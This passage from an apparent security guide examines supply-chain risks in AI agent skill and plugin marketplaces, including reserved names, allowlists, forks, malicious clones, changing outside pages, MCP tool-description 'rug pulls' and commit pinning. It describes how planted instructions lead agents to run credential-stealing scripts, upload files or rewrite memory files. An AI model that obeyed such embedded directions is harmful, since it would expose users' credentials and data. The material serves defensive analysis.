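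Anthropic protects its own names more strictly. It reserves 16 of them, including `claude-plugins-official` and `agent-skills`, and blocks lookalikes such as `official-claude-plugins`. Claude Code checks these names every time it loads a marketplace, because Anthropic sometimes reserves a name that someone is already using. For example, `healthcare` became reserved in version 2.1.205. Claude Code now reports that a third-party marketplace with that name has an untrusted source, and doesn't load it until the user adds it again under another name. Before that version, a marketplace that already had a reserved name kept loading.

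This keeps an outsider from passing off a marketplace as Anthropic's. It doesn't protect team-market or any other company's name, and it doesn't help if someone takes over the repository behind a genuine name. The marketplace's contents can also still change, because a git marketplace, unlike a plugin, can be tied only to a branch or tag, not to an exact commit.

A marketplace's maintainers can also change which plugin a name refers to. If they record in the catalogue that `release-tools` is now `ship-tools`, Claude Code will load the plugin under its new name, rewrite the user's settings and show a one-line notice. If the plugin comes from a remote source, the user has to install it again. Recording renames saves users from broken installations, but users rely on the maintainers to name a true successor.

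A stricter approach is to check a marketplace's name together with its source. Claude Code does this when it suggests plugins to a company's employees, following a rule reproduced in PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*. An administrator lists the marketplaces whose plugins Claude Code may suggest, and a name on the list counts only if the marketplace's source is also in the managed settings. Claude Code ignores a marketplace that has an approved name but comes from a different source.

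### How other agents handle marketplaces

Agent makers now share a plugin format but have no common rules for delivering plugins. Agent Plugins 1.0, a standard from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel, came out on 6 August 2026, and Google has since joined the group behind it. According to Apache Magpie, the standard deliberately leaves out installation and marketplaces. The same plugin can therefore update automatically in one agent and remain out of date in another.

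| Agent | How a marketplace or plugin can arrive without the user adding it | How updates arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | First interactive start, a trusted project's settings, the user's account, or an administrator | Automatically for most official marketplaces, manually by default for others |
| OpenAI Codex | A catalogue in the project's repository, or an administrator | `codex plugin marketplace upgrade` refreshes marketplaces |
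| GitHub Copilot | A project's settings, or an administrator | Automatically if the settings turn this on for a marketplace |
| Cursor | An administrator imports a team marketplace | Automatically for team marketplaces from GitHub; as of July, plugins added by address stayed on their first commit |
| Google's Gemini CLI | The user installs each extension from its address | `gemini extensions update` |

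The Gemini CLI row is based on Apache Magpie's instructions, and the Cursor row is based on forum posts by Cursor staff. The Codex and Gemini CLI rows show manual update commands, but automatic updates may still be on by default.

OpenAI's *Package your plugin* describes a different refresh process from Claude Code's. When Codex refreshes a marketplace, it can install or update the files of any plugin that the configuration mentions, even one that's turned off. A developer who turns off a plugin for a project may therefore still find new copies of it on disk. Codex reads a project's plugin settings only if the user has trusted the project, and those settings override the user's own unless an administrator has enforced a requirement.

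OpenAI's desktop app also reads catalogues from the repository location that Claude Code uses, so a team that set up a marketplace for Claude Code may see it in OpenAI's app too. The two products keep separate caches, so a developer who uses both can have two versions of the same skill.

GitHub lets a company's administrators choose which marketplaces are available in Copilot and which plugins must be on or off. The Copilot program requests these rules when the user signs in. Users whose version is too old must upgrade before the rules apply to them.

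### Administrators' allowlists and their limits

Administrators can limit Claude Code to approved marketplaces with the `strictKnownMarketplaces` setting. Without it, users can add any marketplace. Setting it to an empty list blocks all marketplaces, including Anthropic's. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of a setting with the same name for Copilot's command-line program and the code editor VS Code.

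Claude Code checks the list before it adds or refreshes a marketplace and before it installs or updates a plugin. The matching is mostly exact. If the list includes a repository without a branch, the same repository with a branch doesn't match, and neither does an address with an extra trailing slash. Administrators can instead use a pattern, such as one that allows everything on the company's own git server.

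Overly exact matching is harder to notice in a blocklist than in an allowlist, because users will complain when a marketplace is wrongly blocked, but nobody may notice when one is wrongly let through. Before version 2.1.232, a web address on Claude Code's blocklist blocked only catalogues that Claude Code downloaded as single files, not repositories that it cloned from the same address. Anthropic has since fixed this for repositories added by their web address.

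The allowlist applies to the marketplace, not the individual plugins in it. If Ana's company approves team-market, the marketplace's maintainers can add a plugin from any repository the next day, and the list will still allow it. Separate settings block plugins that a local command produces and plugins that a user loads for a single session.

The same lists can cover claude.ai and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, but Anthropic describes weaker checks there. An owner has to enter the lists in the organization's online settings, because a settings file on an employee's computer affects only Claude Code on that computer. Marketplaces that people added before the lists existed stay until someone removes them. The lists also don't cover plugins that users upload as files, so an owner has to turn off user-created skills to block them.

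Claude Code does check older marketplaces, but this can leave outdated plugins in use. If an administrator introduces an allowlist that omits team-market, Claude Code refuses to install or update anything from it. Anthropic doesn't say that Claude Code also removes plugins already on the machine. If they keep loading, Chloe's copy of release-tools stays at 1.2.0, and the policy blocks the update that would restore the password scan. An administrator who drops a marketplace should therefore find and remove any installed copies of its plugins.

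## Forks, duplicates and clones of the same skill

Anyone can copy a skill's folder in seconds. Most copies are harmless, made because a user wants the skill in a second agent or a team wants to adapt it to its own habits. A few come from strangers who pass their files off as someone else's.

### How one skill becomes many copies

Many installers copy a folder. Public Agent Wiki's *performing-malware-hash-enrichment-with-virustotal skill (Anthropic-Cybersecurity-Skills)*, an entry on a site that re-lists skills, gives two ways to install a skill for looking up suspicious files. Users can run a command that names the author's GitHub repository, or copy the skill's folder into `~/.claude/skills/`, where Claude Code looks for personal skills. Each project also has a `.claude/skills/` folder for skills that everyone on the project shares. A developer can end up with the same skill in both places,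 plus a third copy for another agent that uses a different folder.

Project instruction files get duplicated too. A team that uses two agents may keep the same directions in CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. If someone changes pnpm to npm in only one of them, the two agents will install packages with different tools. The team can avoid this by making one file a link to the other.

Directories can list the same skill more than once between them. The wiki fetched its entry on 10 September 2026, and skills.sh, a directory run by the cloud company Vercel, lists the same skill as *performing malware hash enrichment with virustotal*. Both listings lead back to one collection, which has "Anthropic" in its name but is credited to a user called mukul975. Users get the author's current text if a directory sends them to the author's repository, but if it keeps its own copy, they get the version it last fetched.

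Some publishers also bundle other people's skills. *The Great Agent Skills Land Grab* (Odell, 2026) describes a library that advertises over 1,000 skills. Its skills folder holds about a tenth of that number, padded out with collections from other repositories. Odell blames incentives, since a repository with 50 skills gets more GitHub stars than one with three. When the original author fixes a mistake, the fix doesn't reach these bundles until their publishers copy the skill again.

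### When two copies share a name

When a personal skill and a project skill share a name, Claude Code loads the personal copy, while the Agent Skills guide gives priority to the project copy. Both rules depend on which folder each copy is in, so the loader may pick the older version.

Suppose Ana's team keeps version 1.1 of publish-package in the project folder. Ana's personal folder still has version 1.0, which lacks the password scan, and Chloe's has a draft of version 1.2 that she is trying out. Ben has no personal copy.

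| User | Personal copy | Project copy | Claude Code loads | An agent that follows the guide loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.0, no scan | 1.1 | 1.0, no scan | 1.1 |
| Ben | None | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Chloe | 1.2 draft | 1.1 | 1.2 draft | 1.1 |

The team can't find Ana's problem by inspecting the repository, because her old copy is in her home folder. She has to delete or rename that copy.

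Claude Code's rule keeps a newly downloaded repository from replacing a skill the user already relies on, but a forgotten personal copy can hide the team's fix. Under the guide's rule, the user gets the fix, but anyone who can edit the project can also replace the user's personal skill by reusing its name. The guide's rule seems better for a team that reviews changes to its repository, while Claude Code's is safer for someone who opens many strangers' repositories.

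### When the copies have different names

If Ana renames her old copy `publish-package-old`, the names no longer clash and the agent can load either skill. The model picks a skill by its name and description. Ana's two copies differ in the scan, which is a step in the body, so their descriptions are probably the same and the model has to choose before it can see that difference.

In *SkillRouter*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a skill's body helps in finding the right skill. They had search programs look through about 80,000 skills, most from an open-source collection, for the ones experts had already matched to each of 75 tasks. The best off-the-shelf program ranked a correct skill first for 68% of tasks when it could read the bodies, and for 24% when it had only names and descriptions. The typical description had 21 words and the typical body 704.

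The same program recovered much of the loss, reaching 61%, when a language model rewrote the correct skills' descriptions using their bodies. In these tests, separate search programs looked for one skill among many different ones, so the results don't show how often a coding agent picks the wrong version of a skill. But if two copies have identical descriptions, the descriptions can't help an agent choose between them.

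Stronger models search large collections better. *SkillsVote* (2026) tested newer models on the same pool. With all 79,141 skills included, GPT-5.5's top ten results contained every skill a task needed 16 percentage points more often than those of the search program Zheng and colleagues had built. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did well on small pools, but its performance dropped sharply at 50,000 skills.

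Zheng and colleagues also had to handle duplicates when training their program. For each practice task, they collected ten wrong answers, nine of them chosen for resembling the right skill or belonging to its category. They then removed about 10% of these candidates for being too close to the right skill in name, wording or meaning. Training on the cleaned data raised accuracy by 4 points.

The researchers mostly looked where duplicates were likely, so that 10% isn't the share of duplicates in the whole pool. Many of the skills they removed were probably not copies. They note that different authors often write skills for the same job independently and under different names.

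### A skill that improved in two places

Rajiv Pant's *Managing AI agent skills at scale* (2026) describes an unintended fork. Pant, a software executive, published 22 skills in March. Five days later, one of them, a checklist for daily routines, existed in two versions. The installed copy had new steps for logging in to Slack and handled long threads better. The copy in the git repository had a reorganized evening checklist and a new step to check that the skill's required tools were present.

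When Pant's installer detected that the installed copy of a skill differed from the repository copy, it printed a warning and then overwrote the installed copy. For this skill, that would have deleted a week of improvements. Copying in the other direction would have deleted the improvements in the repository.

Overwriting can also erase a user's settings. Nine of Pant's 38 skills needed values that differ between users, such as file paths and Slack channels. Pant moved these into a table near the top of each skill so that whoever merges two versions can keep the user's values while adopting the new instructions.

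### Why the newest copy shouldn't always win

When a skill has forked, each copy can contain changes that the other lacks, so keeping only the newest can lose some of them. Keeping the newest works for a stale copy, which the newer version was meant to replace. File dates are also unreliable, because many programs give a copied file the time of copying, and a text from January can then look newer than an edit from March. Version numbers are unreliable too when two people can each call their own next edit 1.2.

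Suppose Dana copied publish-package into her personal folder when the team's newest commit was c94e, which included the scan. She later added a step that posts release notes, and deleted the scan because it raised false alarms. Meanwhile, in commit e07b, the team added a step that asks the user before publishing.

| Step | Original (c94e) | Dana's copy | Team's copy (e07b) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
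| Ask the user before publishing | No | No | Yes | The team added it |
| Scan for passwords and keys | Yes | No | Yes | Dana deleted it |
| Post the release notes | No | Yes | No | Dana added it |

If a program compares only Dana's copy with the team's, the first two rows look the same, because in both the team's copy has a step that Dana's lacks. To determine that the team added one step and Dana deleted the other, the program also needs the version both copies started from.

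This is called a three-way comparison. The usual rule is to accept any change that only one side made, and to have a person decide when both sides changed the same step differently. Here the result would include the confirmation step and the release notes but not the password scan, because Dana deleted it and the team didn't change it. The comparison shows who changed what, but not whether a deletion was wise, so a team could reasonably require a person to approve the removal of any safety step.

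To make this comparison possible, Pant's installer writes a small file for each skill that records its source repository, path, commit and installation time. The commit is essential because git can use it to retrieve the original text. If that version is no longer available, Pant advises keeping both copies and resolving their differences explicitly. The file helps an honest maintainer, but it doesn't prove where a skill came from, because anyone can write or copy it.

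Pant leaves the merging to an agent that follows a skill written for it. The agent reads all three versions, combines compatible changes and shows the user any real conflict. Pant expects the agent to resolve most differences without help because people usually add to a skill rather than contradict it. That's plausible for a checklist, but Pant gives no count of merges or mistakes. The merged text is also a new version that neither the author nor the user has read, and its digest matches neither copy.

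By October 2026, Pant's instructions had changed to avoid the fork. Under the new version, users improve the skill in the source repository, reinstall it and check the installed copy against the source. This is simpler for people who control the source. Someone who has edited a stranger's skill can only propose the change to its author or maintain a fork.

### Impersonation in public directories

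Some people copy a name or a skill to deceive. For *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two directories that index public GitHub repositories. The total adds the two directories' counts together, so a skill listed in both probably counts twice.

The researchers narrowed the collection to 4,287 skills by searching the files for 14 suspicious patterns. They ran each skill in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and keys, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers independently reviewed those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection.

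One actor made 85 of the 157 skills from a template. Each posed as an integration for a different brand, with the brands drawn from 15 industries. All 85 shared 26 identical lines, including assurances that the user's credentials were safe. This was a failure of provenance, because the actor had borrowed well-known names but not necessarily anyone's skill, so a user might have found no genuine original to compare with. A directory that finds one of these skills can easily detect the rest by searching for the shared lines.

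Another malicious skill was an almost exact clone of a legitimate skill for making presentations. The clone added three lines to the original's 484, directing the agent to run a "backup" script that secretly uploaded the user's files. A reader could easily miss those lines, but a comparison with the original would have shown them immediately.

The figure of 157 is a minimum. The researchers checked a sample of 413 suspicious skills that they hadn't confirmed as malicious. About 1.9% were attacks the test had missed, which would mean roughly 80 more if the sample is representative. Another 93.2% contained triggers that hadn't activated during the 60-second test, and some of those skills may also be malicious.

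VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) gives a much higher rate of malicious skills, 18.5%. VirusTotal, a service that scans files people submit, analysed 35,878 skills for Part III of its series "From Automation to Infection" in October 2026 and classed 6,637 of them as malicious.

The two rates don't show that malicious skills became a hundred times more common between January and October. People may be more likely to submit a skill to a scanner if they already suspect it, and VirusTotal used a different method to decide what counts as malicious. Neither total is a count of separate attacks. VirusTotal describes four malicious skills named `api-helper` and 14 that end with the same kind of hidden line.

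Its finding that 62% of the malicious skills contained no malicious code, only harmful directions in ordinary language, matters more for clones. Someone can therefore make a copied skill malicious by adding a sentence, and a check that compares only the scripts will miss it. In 90 skills, the directions were also hidden from a person viewing the file normally, for example in a comment that GitHub's page doesn't display. Comparing the raw files would still reveal the addition.

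### The cloned Paperclip skills

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how an attacker copied the whole repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub account with a similar name in the summer of 2026. The attacker waited before changing the copy's skills, and didn't need access to Paperclip's own repository.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Did the skill files differ from Paperclip's? |
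|---|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker copied the repository | No |
| 5 July | skills.sh first showed installs of the cloned skills | No |
| 6 July | The attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the repository | No |
| 11 July | The attacker added malicious directions to the skills' documents | Yes |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories | Yes |

From 5 to 10 July, the skill files were identical to Paperclip's, and the only warning sign in the listing was the account name. From 11 July the text differed, but the skills kept the same address and their existing installs.

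The changed skills led agents to download and run a program that stole passwords and keys. The skills also described the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip, so an agent that relied on them to find the official source would have gone to the attacker's copy instead.

The malicious skills stayed up for about three weeks. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, where other researchers caught the first in under two hours and the second within one. Many more people have spent years looking for malware on PyPI, though two packages are too few to measure how much better its defences are.

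### What install counts show

By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the cloned Paperclip skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* put "1.7 million downloads" in its headline, although the article explains that these weren't unique users. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people were affected.

The total of 1.7 million installs adds up the counters of several skills. On 11 July, the leading skill had 7,800 installs and the six skills together had 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. Later, several individual counters were close to 300,000. This suggests that most installations fetched all the skills at once. If so, the total came from roughly 300,000 installation runs, and one person or automated job could have made many of those.

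Installing a skill also didn't always mean running the malicious program. Some installs happened before 11 July, though a later update could have brought in the changes. Even after that date, the main skill files described ordinary tasks, and the harmful command was in a setup document that the agent was to open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. But the counter presumably missed people who copied the folder directly from GitHub or got it from another directory.

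Install counts are weak evidence that a skill is safe, because people install skills before anyone has studied them. In this case, people began installing the clone while its skill files were still identical to the originals. Install counts do show that a listing attracted attention, and the cloned skills ranked eighth on the site's trending list on 11 July.

### Why copies survive removal

A directory can delete its own listing, but it usually has no control over the other places that hold the skill.

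| What someone removes | What stops | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| A listing in one directory | New users finding the skill there | The repository, other listings, installed copies |
| The source repository | New installs from that address | Forks, bundles with their own copy, installed copies |
| The folder on one computer | That agent loading that copy | Copies for other agents, files the skill changed |

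The directories removed 147 of the 157 malicious skills within 30 days of Liu and colleagues reporting them, but that doesn't show how many installed copies are still in use. Zenity Labs warns that the Paperclip clone's instructions may remain in other repositories, in aggregators and on users' machines. TechRadar says people who installed the skills have to remove them by hand.

Even a harmless demonstration can keep circulating. VirusTotal found a set of testing guidelines that listed "snyk-labs" as its author. Someone had redistributed it through another service, TomeVault. It contained a hidden instruction to open the Calculator program, which security researchers often use to show that an attack would work. A user who installed this copy might not have known that it was probably a demonstration.

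A company can look for leftover copies by comparing digests. The Paperclip attacker put the same malicious document, byte for byte, in seven places in the repository, so one digest would match all seven. But a digest finds only exact copies. VirusTotal also found a malicious security checklist and two copies with the same wording but a different web address, so a digest of the first wouldn't match the other two. A search for similar text would find them, but it would also find harmless forks, so someone has to read the results.

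Deleting every copy of a malicious skill may not end its influence on an agent. Some of the skills VirusTotal examined had agents write new directions into AGENTS.md or into a memory file that the agent reads in later sessions. Whoever removes a malicious skill therefore also has to check the files it could have edited. Zenity advises treating any machine that ran the Paperclip clone's program as fully compromised and replacing its passwords and keys.

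## Content that changes after it was reviewed

A reviewer who read the cloned Paperclip skills on 5 July would have found nothing wrong, because the attacker hadn't changed the text yet, but that verdict was out of date six days later. Reviews of skills with no malicious author can also go out of date, because the reviewer can only judge the text that exists that day and the agent acts on whatever it reads afterwards.

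### How content changes between review and use

Suppose the security team at Ana's company approves release-tools on Monday, and Ana's agent uses the plugin on Friday. In between, several things can change what the agent reads or who controls it:

| What changes after Monday | Who can change it | Does the SKILL.md on Ana's machine change? |
|---|---|---|
| A web page that the agent has to read for the task | Whoever runs the website | No |
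| The owner of the plugin's repository | The old owner, or someone who takes over the address | Only if the new owner edits it and Ana updates |
| The plugin's files | The plugin's maintainer | Only when Ana updates |
| The description of a tool on a connected server | Whoever runs the server | No |

Comparing a SKILL.md file with its approved digest can detect a change to the file itself, but not a change to a web page or tool description, because the file would still match the version the team approved.

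### Instructions at an outside address

Authors often have good reasons to send an agent to a web page. If a skill covers a new programming tool, a copy of the tool's documentation would be out of date as soon as the tool changed. A link gives the agent the current text, but nobody can know in advance exactly what the agent will read.

Suppose step 3 of publish-package is to publish the package as described on the team's release page. On Wednesday, a colleague tidies that page and accidentally removes the line about trying the test server first. On Friday, Ana's agent publishes straight to the public registry, even though the skill's version and digest haven't changed since Monday.

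Anthropic's documentation warns that skills that fetch content from outside addresses are risky because the content can change after someone has vetted the skill, according to The Hacker News (2026). AIR, a New York security firm, counted more than 17,800 public add-ons that rely on untrusted outside sources of instructions, according to *AIR launches AI firewall with USD $50 million backing* (Salivio, 2026). These add-ons have 6.7 million installations, an average of about 376 each. "Untrusted" is AIR's label, and the count doesn't show how many of those sources have changed for the worse.

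### AIR's demonstration in June 2026

AIR tested the problem with its own skill, brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page for a company's brand using Google's design tool Stitch. The skill sent agents to an outside page that AIR controlled for the setup directions. At first, that page led to Google's real documentation.

The maintainers of a marketplace repository with 156 skills accepted the skill after a few days, and AIR advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. Once the skill was in wide use, AIR changed the outside page so that agents would download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

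AIR says that every scanner it tried rated the skill as safe, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA and the ones on skills.sh. The scanners examined the files in the skill's folder, which were harmless. But the skill was safe only as long as the outside page was harmless too, and that page later became harmful. This was also a failure of provenance, because users had to assume that the page belonged to Google. The repository's 36,000 GitHub stars weren't evidence that this skill was safe, because people had given them to the whole collection.

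AIR counted roughly 26,000 agents, using the email addresses that the script sent back. This is better evidence than a directory's install counter, because an agent had to run the script to be included. The total may still be higher than the number of people, since someone who used the skill on two computers could appear twice unless AIR removed repeated addresses.

AIR sells a firewall for AI agents and runs a marketplace of add-ons it has vetted, so it benefits when companies worry about public marketplaces. The Hacker News notes that AIR's write-up ended with a pitch for that marketplace, and that nobody outside the firm has confirmed the 26,000 figure.

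### What the public record shows

*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, September 2026) reconstructs the experiment from AIR's report and from records on GitHub, including the pull request, its review and the skill's files. The GitHub records confirm AIR's account of how the experiment began, but not the scale AIR reported.

| Claim | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|
| A marketplace repository accepted the skill | Anyone, from the records on GitHub |
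| The skill's main file contained no malicious code | Anyone who reads it |
| The link's address wasn't Google's | Anyone who compares the addresses |
| AIR prepared the experiment in less than an hour | Only AIR |
| AIR changed the page after people had installed the skill | Mainly AIR, since GitHub keeps no record of outside pages |
| About 26,000 agents ran the script, some on company accounts | Only AIR |

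AIR's own description of the experiment has also become stronger. In June, it reported a harmless script that collected email addresses. In September, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* described the same experiment as having "seized control of over 26,000 agents". A real attacker's script could have done more than send an address, but how much more would have depended on each agent's permissions and on whether it ran in a sandbox. AIR can't have known that for every user, so "reached" is safer than "seized control of".

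The weakness would be the same if AIR's skill had reached only 500 agents, because the scanners would still have approved it without knowing what its users' agents would read. Three weeks before AIR's report, another security firm, Trail of Bits, had already got past several of the same scanners.

### Repositories that change hands

Repositories often change owners for ordinary reasons. A maintainer loses interest and hands the project to a volunteer, or a company buys it. The address can stay the same, so users may not notice the change, and the next update comes from someone the original reviewer never considered.

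In the hostile version, which AIR calls SkillJacking, someone gains control of the repository behind a skill that people already use. According to AIR, this affected 925 skills and 134,000 agents. Users and directory operators had assumed that the address still belonged to the same owner.

These numbers are harder to interpret than the 26,000. AIR gives them in *Plugin4Shell* without explaining how it counted. It writes that the skills "were hijacked", which could mean that criminals took them over or that AIR did so itself as a demonstration. The 134,000 works out to about 145 agents per skill. If AIR added up install counts, an agent with five skills from one repository would count five times, much like the installs of the Paperclip clones.

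An earlier count suggests that a few repositories can account for many skills. CraftedSignal (2026) reported in March that 121 skills and seven repositories were open to a takeover of this kind. The most popular skill had a little over 2,000 downloads. If all 121 skills came from those seven repositories, that is about 17 per repository, and at the same ratio AIR's 925 skills would come from about 50. The number of repositories would therefore be a better measure of how often this happens, but *Plugin4Shell* doesn't give it.

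A directory could reduce the risk by recording the owner's account along with the address and holding back updates when the account changes. A pin to one commit should also keep a new owner's edits out, although AIR found that several agents didn't check their pins properly.

### Updates from a trusted maintainer

Most changes after a review are probably ordinary updates. When the release-tools team accidentally dropped the password scan from version 1.2.0, the repository had the right owner and the update came through the right channel. A reviewer who had approved version 1.1.0 had never seen the new text, but the new version kept the old approval because users approve a skill rather than a specific version.

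Users often can't see what an update changes. The security company Orca Security studied a skills marketplace where updates arrived without a changelog or a diff (a list of the changed lines). AppSec Adventures' *Skill Issues* (2026) reports that Orca also showed that a skill could pass the marketplace's audit and then become harmful through a later update, which the marketplace in effect treated as already audited.

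An update can also come from someone who has stolen a maintainer's credentials, so trusting the maintainer does not protect users. In November 2026, AIR reported a campaign called TrojanPony, in which counterfeit skills stole developers' credentials and infected further software projects. *AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, reports that 487 GitHub repositories were affected.

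Sometimes the change happens on the user's own machine. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes a malicious skill that replaced Claude's built-in skill for creating skills with a lookalike, without notifying the user. A company could have reviewed the original carefully and still have had agents following the replacement, because an installed file can change without an update from its publisher.

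### Tool descriptions from MCP servers

An agent can also receive directions from a server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for agents to find and use outside tools, such as a company's database or ticket system. An MCP server is a program that offers these tools and provides each one's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Securing the AI Agent*).

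The model uses the description to decide when and how to call the tool, so the description works much like a very short instruction file. Suppose a server offers a tool for uploading packages:

| Day | Description that the server sends |
|---|---|
| Monday | Uploads a package to the public registry. Ask the user before calling this tool. |
| Friday | Uploads a package to the public registry. |

Ana has installed nothing and no file on her machine has changed, but from Friday her agent may upload packages without asking.

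Yang and colleagues, of Tencent's Zhuque Lab, point out that the model receives these tool descriptions as trusted context. The attacks on MCP they list include the "rug pull", in which a server's operator changes a tool after the user has approved it. The user assumed the server would keep sending the description they saw.

The risk depends on where the server runs. If it runs on the user's computer at a fixed version, its descriptions normally change only when someone updates it. If it runs on the internet, its operator can change them at any time. Every user then gets the correction to a misleading description without doing anything, but has no older copy to return to if the new description is wrong.

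Yang and colleagues' scanner can examine a server's source code or test the server while it is running. For a server on the internet, the source code may not match what the operator is running today. A live test shows the descriptions agents would receive, but only at the time of the test.

### Why a scan at publication can't be enough

A scanner's verdict covers only the files it reads, and even a perfect scanner can't check text that hasn't been written yet. When AIR's skill passed its checks, the page that later caused the trouble didn't exist. A better scanner might have flagged the link as suspicious, but it couldn't have found the script.

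Scanners also miss harmful content that is already there when they scan, though better tools can catch some of it. In February 2026, researchers disclosed several malicious campaigns on ClawHub, the marketplace for an agent called OpenClaw. ClawHub then added screening by VirusTotal and another tool, ClawScan, and now blocks downloads of skills flagged as malicious. Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, examined the marketplace from February to May and still found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw banned the accounts behind them.

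Other marketplaces have mostly responded by removing skills after a report, as Vercel and GitHub did with the Paperclip clones. But AIR's own skill wasn't removed everywhere. On 23 September, three months after AIR published its report, Hoppe found the file still in the marketplace repository that had accepted it. Its text is harmless, which may be why nobody took it down, but anyone who installs it depends on an outside page that AIR can rewrite.

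Orca asked platforms for changes including continuous scanning and updates that users can inspect in detail. These would matter more than another scanner at publication because they apply to later versions.

### Scanning again

A marketplace or company can repeat its scans. If a scan runs every 24 hours, a harmful change that the scanner recognizes will go unnoticed for 12 hours on average and 24 at most. The Paperclip clones stayed up for about three weeks after the attacker changed them, so even a weekly scan might have helped.

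Repeated scans take little computing time, but someone has to read the results. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a nightly scan at Workloft, which runs a fleet of agents. The scan uses SkillSpector, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files, and a full run takes less than six minutes.

The first scan produced 276 serious warnings, not counting thousands of repeat warnings from a single rule. Alfred and Bob read all 276 and found nothing malicious. Seven were accurate, including warnings about older skills that had the agent read a password file directly. The other 269 were false alarms, some of them about skills that quoted a typical attack to warn the agent about it.

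The nightly scan now reports only findings that nobody has reviewed, so most of the reading had to be done only once. SkillSpector also blocked nine of the ten harmful skills that Alfred and Bob planted as a test. That's encouraging, but they wrote those skills, and real attackers may write different ones.

The Workloft scan runs without a network connection, which is a sensible precaution with a third-party program, but the scanner therefore can't open any page that a skill links to. If Workloft had installed AIR's skill, the scanned files would have been the same every night, even after AIR changed the linked page.

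A scanner can instead run the skill and watch what it does. Zenity (2026) offers a free service, AI Total, that does this in a contained environment. Such a test can follow a link and show what the page contains that day. But the test has to run long enough, and with the right task, to activate the skill's triggers. Many triggers stayed inactive in Liu and colleagues' 60-second test.

Repeated scans are also useful only if someone can act on a bad result. According to Salivio, AIR's product lets a security team see which agents depend on an add-on and withdraw it from all of them. A company without such a tool would have to find and delete the copies itself.

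### Banning outside references

A marketplace could refuse any skill that directs an agent to instructions elsewhere, a rule that would have kept out AIR's skill. Reviewers would then see all the text the skill's author wants the agent to follow.

The ban would also affect many legitimate skills. Their authors would have to copy outside documentation into the skill and keep it current, and users would have stale copies whenever an author fell behind or they didn't update. The rule is also hard to apply, because a link to a tool's home page may be there for human readers in one sentence and may direct the agent in another. Hoppe notes that almost everything in AIR's skill was good practice for a new tool, and that the only thing wrong was where the link went.

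A list of approved addresses seems like a better compromise. A reviewer can check once that Google's documentation is on Google's site, and the agent program can then block other addresses while the skill is in use. AIR's page wouldn't have been on the list, unless the reviewer had made the same mistake as everyone else. The approved pages can still change, but only people the reviewer has chosen to trust can change them. This works best for companies that can restrict their agents' network access, because a rule that is only in a marketplace's guidelines has no effect once the skill is running.

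A ban or a list of web addresses doesn't help with ordinary updates or changes of ownership. Either would cover MCP servers only if the company also restricted which servers its agents may connect to, and even then an approved server could change its descriptions.

### Asking the user again

The agent program could also ask for approval again whenever the content changes. It would store a digest of the text the user approved and compare it with a digest of the new text before giving that text to the model. If the digests differed, it would keep using the old copy, show the changed lines and ask whether to accept them. Claude Code already does something similar for the local commands that generate some plugins.

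The same method would work for MCP. The program could store a digest of each tool's description and withhold the tool if the description changed. In the upload example, Ana would see on Friday that the sentence about asking the user had disappeared. She couldn't safely keep using the old version, because the server might also have changed what the tool does, but she could refuse to use the tool until she had asked the operator.

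Checking content against an approved digest works less well for outside web pages. An agent usually opens a page with the same tool whether it is looking for instructions or facts, so the program can't easily identify which pages need approval. Many pages also change constantly in trivial ways, such as the date at the top, and each change produces a new digest.

People may also stop reading the requests. A user with 20 plugins that each change once a week would get more than 1,000 requests a year. The program could ask only when an update needs more access, for example to a new password or command. But an update that deletes the password scan from publish-package needs no new access, so the program would not ask the user about it. Nor would it ask about an added harmful sentence that required only the access the agent already has.

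A company can avoid most of these requests by having one person review each change for everybody. That person would see the whole diff, could learn what normal updates look like, and would have time to ask why an update removed a safety step. Employees would keep the approved version until the review was finished, which would delay urgent fixes. That delay is probably worth accepting for plugins that can publish software or read passwords, but few companies would bother with a review for a skill that formats meeting notes.

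## Pinning a plugin to one commit, and a case where the pin was not checked

A marketplace can keep a reviewed plugin from changing by pinning it to the commit the reviewer read. If the security team at Ana's company approves release-tools at one commit and records that commit's identifier in the catalogue, later commits shouldn't reach anyone until the team records a new one. The pin depends on the agent program checking what it downloads, and until the summer of 2026, Claude Code and three other major coding agents didn't check properly.

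### What a pin needs

To enforce a pin, the agent program needs an identifier computed from the plugin's content. After fetching the plugin, it checks that the content matches the identifier.

Commit identifiers and digests are suitable for pinning because they depend on the content. A branch moves with every commit, so its name doesn't pin a version. A tag such as `v1.2.1` usually marks a release, and most authors never move it, but anyone with sufficient rights to the repository can point it to a different commit.

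The comparison between the requested commit and the one received is easy to leave out, because everything seems to work without it. If a program records the commit it requested as the one it installed, the record is the same whatever arrived.

A pinned entry in a Claude Code catalogue might look like this (the identifier is invented):

```
{
  "name": "release-tools",
  "source": {
    "source": "github",
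    "repo": "our-team/release-tools",
    "ref": "v1.2.1",
    "sha": "7b1e4c0d9a52f3861c7e0b94d2a6f5183e9c4d70"
  }
}
```

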